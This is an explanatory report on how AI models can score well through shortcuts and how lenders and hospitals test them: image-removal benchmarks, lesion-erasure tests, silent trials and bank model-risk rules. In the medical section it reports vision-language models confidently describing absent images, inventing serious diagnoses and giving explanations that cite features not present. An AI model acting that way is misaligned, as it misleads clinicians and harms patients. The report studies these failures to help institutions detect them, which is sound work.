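Investors had also sued over the events of 2022, alleging that the model could not account for economic conditions. In September 2023, a federal judge in Ohio allowed part of that case to proceed. Mealey's *Judge Statements That AI Lending Platform Is Magical Were Optimistic Puffery* (2023) reports that the judge held that praise for the model's "magical" abilities was mere promotion, but that the claim that it could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems in risky times was specific enough to test. The judge did not decide whether that claim was false.

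### Shortcut or economic shock

The loans people were repaying in 2020 and early 2021 earned high returns partly because government payments had reduced defaults across most kinds of lending. An investor who credited those returns entirely to Upstart's model was mistaken. This does not show that the model used a shortcut, because a sound model would also have had an unusually good year, followed by a bad one when the support ended.

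The answer depends on what the model predicted for the loans of 2021. If it still predicted pre-pandemic default rates, the later losses came from conditions worse than those before 2020, an ordinary economic shock. If it had lowered its predictions because borrowers were repaying so well, it had learned a shortcut, a link between borrowers and repayment that held only while the government was sending money. In the table's example, a lender that had adopted the stimulus-era default rate of 4% for the medium-risk group would have charged less interest and lost about 1% afterwards, instead of earning 3%. Upstart's aim of reacting faster than anyone else to new repayment data increases this risk, because the fastest model would have been the first to base its predictions on stimulus-era repayment.

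Upstart could separate the two explanations by scoring the 2021 applicants with the version of the model it used in February 2020. Suppose the old version predicts that 10% of them will default, the version used in 2021 predicted 7%, and 14% actually defaulted. About 3 of the 7 percentage points of error would then come from what the model learned during the stimulus, and the other 4 from later economic conditions or a change in the borrowers. Comparing the loans with similar ones from other lenders would help show how much each of those two causes contributed to the 4 points.

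The pattern of errors among loans made in 2021 would also help distinguish a general shock from inflated credit records. A general shock should multiply defaults by roughly the same factor among otherwise similar borrowers. If the errors were largest among people who had paused their payments, inflated credit records would be a better explanation.

On the public evidence, an economic shock explains at least part of the losses, since defaults rose on most types of loans. Nothing published shows whether Upstart's predictions had also drifted downwards. It is harder to judge whether the model was too conservative in the 2025 episode, because the applicants it rejected have no repayment records with Upstart to show how many would have defaulted.

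## Medical question-answering models that score well without the image

No one could tell from the returns on Upstart's early loans alone whether the model or the stimulus had produced them. A hospital faces a similar problem when it chooses a model that answers questions about medical images. Developers advertise these models with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A vision-language model, which accepts both text and images, might answer a question about an X-ray by examining the X-ray, but it might also answer from the patient's history, the wording of the question or the list of possible answers.

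The simplest check is to ask every question twice, once with the image and once without it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) divides the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. One of the benchmarks it uses, MicroVQA, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them correctly without the images (456 questions) and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy (43.8/61.5) when the images were removed.

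Guessing inflates this ratio. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time on questions with five options, so a model that only guessed without the image would still have a ratio of 0.33. Subtracting 20 percentage points from both scores lowers GPT-5.1's ratio to 0.57. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is 70% accurate with images would have a ratio of 0.71 if it guessed at random without them.

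### Four models on six benchmarks

*Mirage*, a March 2026 paper from Stanford, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on three medical and three general benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

By Asadi and colleagues' own counts, images added more to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two benchmarks than the model achieved without them. This contradicts their statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images in every pairing of model and benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The ratio of its accuracy without images to its accuracy with them was 0.47 on MicroVQA and 0.49 on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level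 medical questions. Reliance on text therefore varied more between models than the headline range suggests.

On 200 questions with no image attached, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5, for example, wrote a structured report of a normal chest X-ray. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical image, it tended to diagnose serious conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. A doctor whose upload had failed could receive such a report with no warning that the image was missing.

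The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it outscored every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the small model, because it was trained on questions written in the same way. But it had no access to the X-rays, so it would have to give the same answer to identical questions about two different patients. The result shows that the benchmark's questions and options contain enough patterns for a model to reach an expert-level score without the images.

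### Why asking for a guess lowers the score

Researchers who build benchmarks often look for questions that need no image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it scored higher in 23 subjects when it wasn't told the image was missing and in five when told to guess.

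The researchers suggest that the two prompts lead the model to answer in different ways. When nothing indicates that the image is missing, the model describes an image that would suit the question and answers from that description, drawing on patterns in the questions and images it saw during training. When told to guess, it reasons more cautiously from the text. The researchers did not examine the model's internal workings, so this remains a hypothesis. The guessing prompt also asked for a reason, which may have affected accuracy. Whatever the cause, a benchmark screened only by asking models to guess will still contain questions that they can answer without the image.

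### A benchmark with those questions removed

In the team's remedy, B-Clean, the tester gives every candidate model all the questions without the images and doesn't tell the models that the images are missing. The tester then deletes each question that any model answered correctly and scores the models on the rest with the images restored. The tester can also train a text-only model and delete the questions it can answer. Without that optional step, B-Clean kept 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on those 240.

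That fall does not measure how much of the original score came from text, because B-Clean deletes questions that models answer correctly by luck. If three models chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would delete all of those. It also deletes questions that a model could have answered from either the text or the image, which probably leaves a harder set. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

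GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three cleaned benchmarks, but the new gaps were only about 5 questions out of 428 and 10 out of 514, which could easily be due to chance.

### Stress tests on two medical benchmarks

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research had already removed images from medical benchmarks in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025). Their questions came from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, and each combined a short case description with one or more images. The table gives accuracy with and without the images, and the ratio between them.

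| Model | NEJM, with / without | Ratio | JAMA, with / without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89% / 67.56% | 0.84 | 86.59% / 82.91% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95% / 65.01% | 0.81 | 84.84% / 74.93% | 0.88 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.89% / 67.03% | 0.83 | 84.75% / 82.65% | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 66.90% / 37.28% | 0.56 | 69.94% / 68.89% | 0.98 |

GPT-4o seems to rely heavily on images for the NEJM questions and hardly at all for the JAMA questions, so the ratio depends on the questions as much as on the model. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the study similarly judged that the NEJM questions required close attention to the images and that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text.

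The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but it lowers the ratio just as real dependence on the image would.

GPT-5's text-only accuracy apparently came partly from using the original set of answer options as a clue. Shuffling the options lowered accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions. Replacing all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions lowered it to 20.0%, the rate for guessing. With the images present, the same replacement raised accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the wrong answers became easier to rule out. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports a more extreme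 case, in which models given only the options, without the question or image, beat chance on medical exam questions.

In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They treat the drop as a sign of brittle visual reasoning, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. The result is also evidence that GPT-5 used the images, because a model that ignored them would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7%. To reach 51.7%, GPT-5 must have switched from the old correct answer to the new one on at least 35% of the questions.

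Finally, they found that some correct answers came with explanations describing features that were not in the image, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the model used the image. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' accuracy. This may explain part of the gap between guessing and silent omission in *Mirage*, where only the guessing prompt asked for a reason.

### Evidence that models use images

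Images made a large difference in a test based on real consultations. In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,620 cases from a Chinese online hospital in which patients had sent photographs, laboratory reports or scans. They cut each conversation off just before a doctor's reply and had models write that reply, so there were no answer options to exploit. Another model scored the results against a checklist that physicians had refined, adding points for useful advice and subtracting them for unsafe or unsupported statements.

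Without images, the frontier models scored between 23.2 and 35.1 out of 100, and adding patient images raised their scores by 14 to 20 points. Medical-specialised models that accept images gained less than 6 points. These gains don't apply to online consultations in general, because the evaluation included only moments when the images could affect a doctor's reply. The result does show that frontier models can use images when the text is not enough.

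The ratio would have obscured this. A model that rose from 30 to 47 points would still have a ratio of 0.64, because the checklist also includes points for things that don't require the image, such as asking about symptoms.

In some tasks, the text gives almost no information about the answer. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can tell when two brain scans are misaligned. In one version, GPT-6 Astra was right 91.3% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 was right 76.3% of the time. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, scored 50%, no better than guessing.

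Older specialised models also did poorly on a very simple task. *Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) asked models to choose between two captions for an image, one of them with a single medical term replaced at random. Across 65,464 such pairs, four models scored between 49.7% and 61.8%, where guessing gives 50%. One of them, LLaVA-Med, gave a usable answer in fewer than half the tests. The study included no frontier model. Many of its false captions are medical nonsense that a strong language model might reject without seeing the image, so anyone using this benchmark on newer systems should also run it without images.

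### Benchmarks, models or both

A high score without images proves that a benchmark's text gives away many answers, but the model may still use an image when it has one. If the case description and the scan both point to pneumonia, a model can use both and still answer correctly after losing either. Removing the image measures how well the model can answer from the text alone. To test whether the model follows the image, evaluators can replace it with one that contradicts the text.

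A model can also have sound medical reasons for answering from text. Doctors read the patient's history before they look at a scan, because age, symptoms and earlier illnesses change how likely each diagnosis is. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 scored 67% from text alone and 72% with images. A model that relies on the patient's history is using evidence that will still be available in the clinic, but one that relies on how exam writers choose wrong options is using a shortcut, because real cases don't come with five possible answers.

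Relying on the patient's history becomes a problem when a hospital wants an independent reading of the scan. The doctor already knows the history, so a model that only repeats what the history suggests adds nothing when it agrees. Such a model will also fail on patients whose scans show something unexpected.

The problem also comes partly from the models, because two models can have the same score on a benchmark and rely on its images to different degrees. *PathoJev* (2026) reports results for a smaller and a larger version of one model on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions. With images, they scored 94.6% and 95.1%. Without images, the smaller one fell to 62.1%, but the larger one still scored 86.2%. As in Google's experiments with random seeds, the usual score did not show this difference.

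Training does little to discourage a model from ignoring images. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that ignores images with the best possible model that uses them. Under the standard measure of training error, the gap between them is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is given the items after the bar. When the image always settles a yes-or-no question, the gap is 0.69 if the question alone leaves both answers equally likely, but only 0.06 if the question alone makes "yes" 99% likely. In the second case, a model loses very little by ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so they don't teach the model to decline such questions.

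The same team trained models to decline to answer when the image was blank or belonged to another question. Before this training, the models answered 45% to 88% of such questions as if the image were valid. Afterwards, they answered 3% to 18%. But the training also made them sometimes refuse valid images. One model refused 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the random seed.

### Results for newer models

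Developers have since replaced the models in the Stanford and Microsoft studies. The most relevant newer study is *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, November 2026), which tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of Gemini 4 called Argon. No published image-removal test appears to cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra yet.

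When the researchers replaced 183 images with a plain grey picture, none of the nine models reported the finding in question, and all asked for a better image. The apparent improvement on the *Mirage* results may reflect differences between the tests. The newer one gave the models a grey image rather than none, and its instructions explicitly allowed them to request a better one.

The models did much worse when the team erased only the lesion (the abnormal area) and filled the gap with realistic tissue. They were right on 83% to 89% of images where the lesion remained, but they still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of 219 images where it had been erased. On unedited images with no lesion, they reported one 9% to 31% of the time.

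A model might also react to signs of editing rather than to the missing lesion. To check for this, the team made control images by editing an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image and leaving the lesion intact. A model's score was the share of erased images on which it failed to confirm the lesion, minus the same share for the control images. A model that failed to confirm the lesion on 60 of 100 erased images and 12 of 100 control images would score 0.48, and one that gave the same answer for every image would score 0. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score of the nine models, 0.47, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.31.

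Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct, because erasing a lesion can leave other signs of disease. Two specialists examined 36 of the erased images and accepted only 20 as free of the finding. On those 20, the nine models still reported the finding 43% of the time, so imperfect editing does not explain the whole result. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 56%.

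Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on erased and control images. Afterward, it reported a lesion in only 9.6% of images from which one had been erased, and was right on 84.9% of images with the lesion present. But the training did not improve its performance on unedited images, the kind doctors use. The test used 103 pairs of colonoscopy images, each pair showing the same patient with and without a polyp in view. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on unedited pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

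### What a hospital can test before buying

A benchmark score can help a hospital draw up a shortlist, but the hospital needs its own cases to decide whether a model reads images well enough to adopt. Developers are unlikely to have trained on its private records. The hospital should ask questions as its staff would, without answer options, and take the correct answers from later tests or specialist review. Clinicians can first mark which questions need the image. *PathOPEN* (2026) offers a scale for multiple-choice questions, from 0 if the text is enough to identify the answer to 2 if only the image can confirm it.

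The hospital can then run each case under several conditions and change nothing else:

- with the correct image
- with the image silently omitted
- with another patient's image that calls for a different answer
- with the image but without the patient's history

The third condition is the most direct test of whether the model's answers depend on the image. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a model that failed this test. When asked where a large mass was growing from, it answered "the pituitary gland" whether it was given the right image, an unrelated one or a blank one.

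Suppose a hospital tests a model on 200 cases that need the image. The model answers 160 correctly with the image and 90 without it, a gain of 35 percentage points. If adding the image corrected 80 answers and made 10 correct answers wrong, the margin of error on that gain is about 8 points. The test is therefore large enough to show that the image helps, but too small to distinguish two models whose gains differ by 3 points. The hospital should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, and check how often the model refuses to answer when given a valid image.

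For a particular finding, such as a polyp or a collapsed lung, the hospital can use scans of the same patient with and without it. These pairs need no image editing, and the patient's anatomy stays the same. They do not rule out every shortcut, because the later X-ray may also show a chest tube, which the model could rely on instead of the lung.

The hospital should run these tests through the software its staff will use. Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed a missing image more often in consumer chat products than through the APIs that other companies build on. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed much of that protection. The wording of the question also matters. In *Hearsay* (2026), Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of answers about a missing picture of a "skin mole", but refused every time when the prompt said "skin lesion".

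*Hearsay* also describes answers where the model's text acknowledged that the image was missing, but the separate diagnosis field still contained a diagnosis. Hospital software might copy only that field into the patient's record. The tester therefore has to check what reaches the record, and make an upload fail on purpose to see whether anyone notices.

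## Silent trials in hospitals

Archived cases can show whether a model reads images, but not whether it will handle the files, patients and schedules of a working clinic. Hospitals can test that with a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but the people treating them don't see its output. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that a hospital can use the same period to choose alert thresholds and check that the model fits into clinical routines.

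### A kidney model at a Toronto children's hospital

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some cases resolve without treatment, and others involve an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat an ultrasound every three to six months for several years. They may also order a test that requires a radioactive tracer, a needle in a vein and a urinary catheter. The model was meant to predict from ultrasound images which children would need surgery, so that fewer of them would go through this testing.

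The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and held out a random fifth for testing. They set the alert threshold to catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys, because a missed obstruction does the most harm. From August to December 2020, they ran the model on children visiting the clinic. A separate research team recorded the predictions, which the clinical team never saw.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flagged, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it did not flag.

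| Test | Scans (obstructed) | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scans | a random fifth of 1,643 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 (136) | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images re-saved | 523 (136) | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model | 711 (75) | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every scan, including all 387 without an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.50 with a margin of error of zero, which suggests that it gave every image practically the same score. If doctors had been using the model, its output would have supported surgery for every child.

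### Finding the cause

The team suspected three differences between the old and new scans. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed kidneys, up from 36%. The new images also looked different, even after the same cropping and brightness adjustments.

Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Setting all the ages to zero raised it to 0.57, and doing the same for the side gave 0.54. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEG files, a format that discards fine detail, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. When they saved the new images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUROC rose to 0.84.

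The file format was probably not a shortcut. If all the original images were JPEGs, the format could not have helped the model separate obstructed kidneys from the rest. The model had come to depend on a property that all its training and held-out images shared. External validation would not have revealed the problem either if the other hospital had supplied JPEGs.

Re-saving the images restored the model's ranking of patients, but at its original threshold the model now cleared only 26% of unobstructed kidneys. The team therefore retrained the model on both sets of scans. They had used the first trial's scans to choose the repair, so they ran a second silent trial on new scans to get independent evidence. In that trial, the model flagged about 74 of 75 obstructed kidneys and cleared about half of the others. About one in five of the scans it flagged were of obstructed kidneys.

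Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, affected side, ultrasound machine and postal code. They report a specificity above 50% in every group, but their figure for left-sided swelling is 48%. Some groups were very small. The 100% sensitivity for girls came from six obstructed scans, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%, and the 100% for children with both kidneys swollen came from a single scan.

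### Running a silent trial

The Toronto trial included most of the steps that a hospital would need:

1. **Connect the model to live data.** The hospital runs the version it plans to use, with the same data feeds and file formats, and does not change the model during the trial.
2. **Hide the output.** Nobody who treats the patients can see the scores. If some doctors see them, their decisions may change the outcomes that the trial is measuring.
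3. **Fix the threshold and the failure criteria in advance.** A hospital might decide that the model fails if it catches fewer than 80% of cases or raises more than 20 alerts a day. Choosing these limits afterwards makes it easy to excuse a poor result.
4. **Collect outcomes independently.** The people who record the outcomes should not know the predictions. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, which also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.
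5. **Compare subgroups.** The hospital scores the model separately by age, sex, ward and machine, and reports how many positive cases each group contained.
6. **Investigate errors.** The team looks for differences between the old and new data, then tests each suspected cause by changing it alone.
7. **Decide.** The hospital releases the model, abandons it, or repairs it and repeats the trial on new patients.

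The fourth step is hard when the records reflect what doctors already suspected. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) suggests having independent reviewers judge the patient's condition using only the information available at the time. For example, a reviewer might see a patient's records up to 6 a.m. on the third day after pancreatic surgery and decide whether the recovery is off course. The reviewers would not know which patients later had complications, and the hospital would mix those patients' records with others. This takes a lot of staff time, so the paper suggests reviewing only a sample.

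### How many patients a trial needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have the condition, not on the total number in the trial. If the true sensitivity is *p* and the trial includes *n* independent positive cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for *n* gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

For an expected sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 246 positive cases. If 5% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 4,920 patients to find that many. Halving the margin would quadruple both numbers.

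| Margin of error | Positive cases | Patients if 5% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 1,240 |
| 5 points | 246 | 4,920 |
| 3 points | 683 | 13,660 |

A hospital with 100 suitable patients a day would reach 4,920 in about seven weeks. One with ten a day would need 16 months. It might do better to pool its results with those of similar hospitals, while still reporting each hospital separately. Reaching the same precision for a subgroup that makes up a fifth of patients would take about 24,600 patients in all.

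Neither Toronto trial had 246 positive cases. The 75 obstructed scans in the second trial came from only 28 children, and repeated scans of one child tend to resemble each other. At an expected sensitivity of 80%, the trial's margin of error was therefore somewhere between about 9 percentage points, the figure for 75 independent cases, and about 15, the figure for 28.

A much smaller trial can still detect a complete failure. In development, the Toronto model wrongly flagged 31% of unobstructed kidneys. At that rate, the chance of it flagging ten unrelated unobstructed kidneys in a row in the clinic would have been about 1 in 120,000. A hospital can therefore check the first few dozen results for signs of a broken connection before committing to months of data collection.

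### Failures that only live data reveal

A retrospective dataset often looks more complete than the information doctors had at the time. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 8 a.m. and the lab reports the result at 10:30. If the archive lists the result under 8 a.m., the model can use it for a 9 a.m. prediction in a retrospective test but not in live use. Yang and colleagues note that in acute kidney injury, the blood marker can also lag behind the loss of kidney function by hours or days.

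The software around the model can also fail. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running silent trials on microscope slides. The researchers installed it at three institutions in New York and Munich to test a lung-cancer model. It logs each slide's progress, so researchers can measure how often the system finds the eligible cases, how often the model runs successfully and how long the results take. Failures and delays at these steps affect patients as much as the model's accuracy does. If a model catches 95% of the cases it receives, but receives only 80% of all cases in time, it catches 76% overall.

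Kamran and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model using only the scores it produced before a doctor's first order that suggested they suspected sepsis. A silent trial also provides cleaner data for this test, because the software records every score as it is produced and hidden alerts cannot have prompted the orders. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the sign of suspicion in advance and repeating the analysis with other signs, such as a note in the record or a request for a scan. They cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and staff activity, without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, came close to the published accuracy of models with full records. Good overall accuracy in a silent trial could therefore still come largely from what the staff had already noticed.

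### Failures a silent trial misses

A silent trial tests a model under the hospital's current practices, so the model that reads the scanner stamp would pass the trial and fail only after the hospital reassigned its scanners.

Extending the trial helps only if something relevant changes in the extra months. The hospital can list the changes it expects, such as a new laboratory system or a new intake of junior doctors, and run the trial through them. It can sometimes also break a suspected link on purpose, for example by sending 40 randomly chosen routine patients to the stamping scanner. A model that relies on the stamp would flag nearly all of them, and the test would require little more than some extra walking.

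A silent trial also can't detect effects that begin when doctors use the model, such as the danger of sending asthma patients home, because nobody acts on the hidden scores. It can count false alarms but can't show whether staff would start to ignore them. Showing that patients benefit takes a randomised trial. A hospital has to run the silent trial before it relies on the model, because alerts already in use, like Epic's, are hard to hide again.

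### What published trials measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched for trials published between 2015 and 2025. It identified 891 articles and included 75, which, according to Campanella and colleagues, covered 16 countries. The published version appeared in *Nature Health* in early 2026.

The great majority of the 75 studies reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer checked the model's output against a clinical finding established at the site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Even a careful check shows only how often a model is right, not why. To learn why, researchers have to change or remove a suspected cue, as the Toronto team did with the file format.

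The Toronto data contain another cue worth testing. Staff often measure a swollen kidney's front-to-back diameter during the ultrasound, and in the original data this measurement was missing for 58% of unobstructed scans but only 4% of obstructed ones. If measuring left marks on the saved image, a model could have learned that marked kidneys tend to be obstructed. Staff measured almost every kidney in the silent trials, so the marks would have appeared on healthy kidneys too. This could help explain why the repaired model still flagged so many of them. There are more ordinary explanations, such as a different mix of patients, and the researchers may have cropped out any marks. Kwong and colleagues do not report checking for this cue, though they could have compared the model's scores on the same kidney with and without marks.

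Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes one of the reviewers, Lana Tikhomirov, as saying that some trials focused on metrics that were not clinically useful. No formal guidelines for silent trials existed at the time of the review. An international group called CANAIRI, led by Melissa McCradden, plans to write some by consensus. According to Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, the group wants trials to cover staff behaviour, costs, legal questions and patients' views as well as accuracy. McCradden, who worked at the Toronto hospital, calls the silent trial "the algorithm graveyard" because so many models fail there. If she is right, the published trials may overstate how often models succeed, since hospitals have less reason to write up a model they have dropped.

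### From silent use to routine use

Passing a silent trial justifies a cautious start, such as using the model on one ward while the old procedure keeps running alongside it. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that each further stage have acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, and a way to go back. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) sets out a similar four-phase plan, which also covers software that regulators do not class as a medical device.

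A hospital can also keep scores hidden from staff for a randomly chosen group of patients. This helps to distinguish events that staff prevented from risks that the model overestimated. Suppose a model gives 1,200 patients a 20% risk of deterioration. Staff see the scores of 1,000 of them, and 12% of those deteriorate. If 20% of the 200 patients with hidden scores deteriorate, the predictions were right and the warnings probably helped. If only 12% do, the model was overestimating the risk. With groups of this size, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points. Hiding scores becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that they help, so the best time to make this comparison is early.

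After release, the hospital has to notice when conditions change. Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they arrive slowly. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, ask how many patients a model must misclassify before a hospital can detect a drop in performance. If a precise estimate of sensitivity requires 246 confirmed cases, a hospital with 20 a month needs about a year to collect them. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% at the start of that year, the model would miss about 25 more patients by the end of it.

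Drift alarms give a faster but less reliable warning. They track the model's inputs and outputs, such as patients' average age or the share of cases flagged, and alert staff when these move outside a set range. Andersen and colleagues caution that how such changes relate to accuracy is highly unpredictable. In Toronto, an alarm on patients' age would have gone off in the first silent trial, although adjusting for age barely helped. An alarm on file format would have revealed the real cause, but only if someone had thought to monitor it. An alarm on the output would have been simplest, since the model was flagging every scan.

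The share of flagged cases that have the condition is a common outcome measure, but it can also mislead when the condition becomes rarer. Between the repaired first trial and the second, the share of the Toronto model's flagged scans that had an obstruction fell from about 32% to 20%, while the share of all scans that had one fell from 26% to 11%. Dividing the share among flagged scans by the share among all scans gives the "lift", one of the measures that Andersen and colleagues describe. It rose from 1.2 to 1.9, so a flag had become more informative.

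A withdrawal rule states in advance what happens when an alarm goes off. On the platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), the model goes back to silent mode for retesting after an alarm, and staff return to an earlier version if the problem persists. Alarm limits need to be set carefully because staff who see too many false alarms may stop responding. A stable model with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each monthly check has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Requiring two breaches of the limit in a row before an alarm would make false alarms much rarer but delay the response to a real fault by a month. To be able to withdraw the model, the hospital must also keep enough staff who can do the work without it.

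### Regulators' requirements and hospitals' practice

Most formal duties to monitor models after approval fall on manufacturers. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, for instance, requires manufacturers to keep a surveillance system for the devices they sell. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight of medical AI into real-world use during 2026, and that patients will benefit only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring. Silent trials remain largely voluntary, and McCradden has called for them to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools.

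In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, but the agency had made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The rules for generative AI, which includes the models that answer questions about scans, are at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on monitoring such devices after sale, and American and British regulators were still working on their approach in October (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

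The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has no central way to track how they perform in hospitals, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). The agency has hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to build a national monitoring system with a group of volunteer hospitals. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so the first public results will not come soon. Yesil also reports that draft guidance in Britain would limit five AI tools for prostate imaging to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption. This resembles a staged release, because someone has to review the evidence by a set date before more hospitals depend on the tools.

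There is little published evidence that hospitals monitor their models in the way these plans assume, so a hospital has few proven monitoring programmes to copy. Of the 39 sources on monitoring methods that Andersen and colleagues found, only nine described a method that anyone had tested or used in clinical practice. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for peer-reviewed evidence up to February 2026 and included 18 studies, only some of which followed a model in live use. Most of the direct evidence came from wealthy countries, and much of it from radiology. Hospitals may do more monitoring than they publish, and El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search vendors' documents or hospitals' internal reports.

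## Bank rules for checking credit models

Hospitals largely decide for themselves how closely to monitor a model, but American banks have had detailed guidance since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter document that they do not enforce. Neither document prescribes particular statistics, so lenders rely on a few standard checks that the industry developed.

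### The 2011 guidance

The main principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. These people need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. Frank Raiter's group at S&P had the competence to see that the agency's mortgage model underestimated risk, but lacked the influence to make the agency adopt a better one.

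Under the OCC's (2011) guidance for national banks, validators assess a model's conceptual soundness before the bank uses it. They review the theory, the data and the choice of inputs, and check whether the data resemble the bank's own borrowers. They also vary the inputs, one at a time and together, to see whether the predictions respond sensibly. A reviewer who did this with the pneumonia model could have questioned its asthma rule without waiting for any patient to be harmed.

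Once the model is in use, bank staff monitor it by checking that the inputs are still accurate, comparing its predictions with those of other models, and studying overrides (cases where someone rejects the model's recommendation). If overrides keep improving the results, the model probably needs revision.

The bank also compares forecasts with outcomes, for example by back-testing the model on a period not used to build it. The guidance states that tests on held-out samples "are not substitutes for back-testing". Nine years later, D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with equal held-out scores can behave differently.

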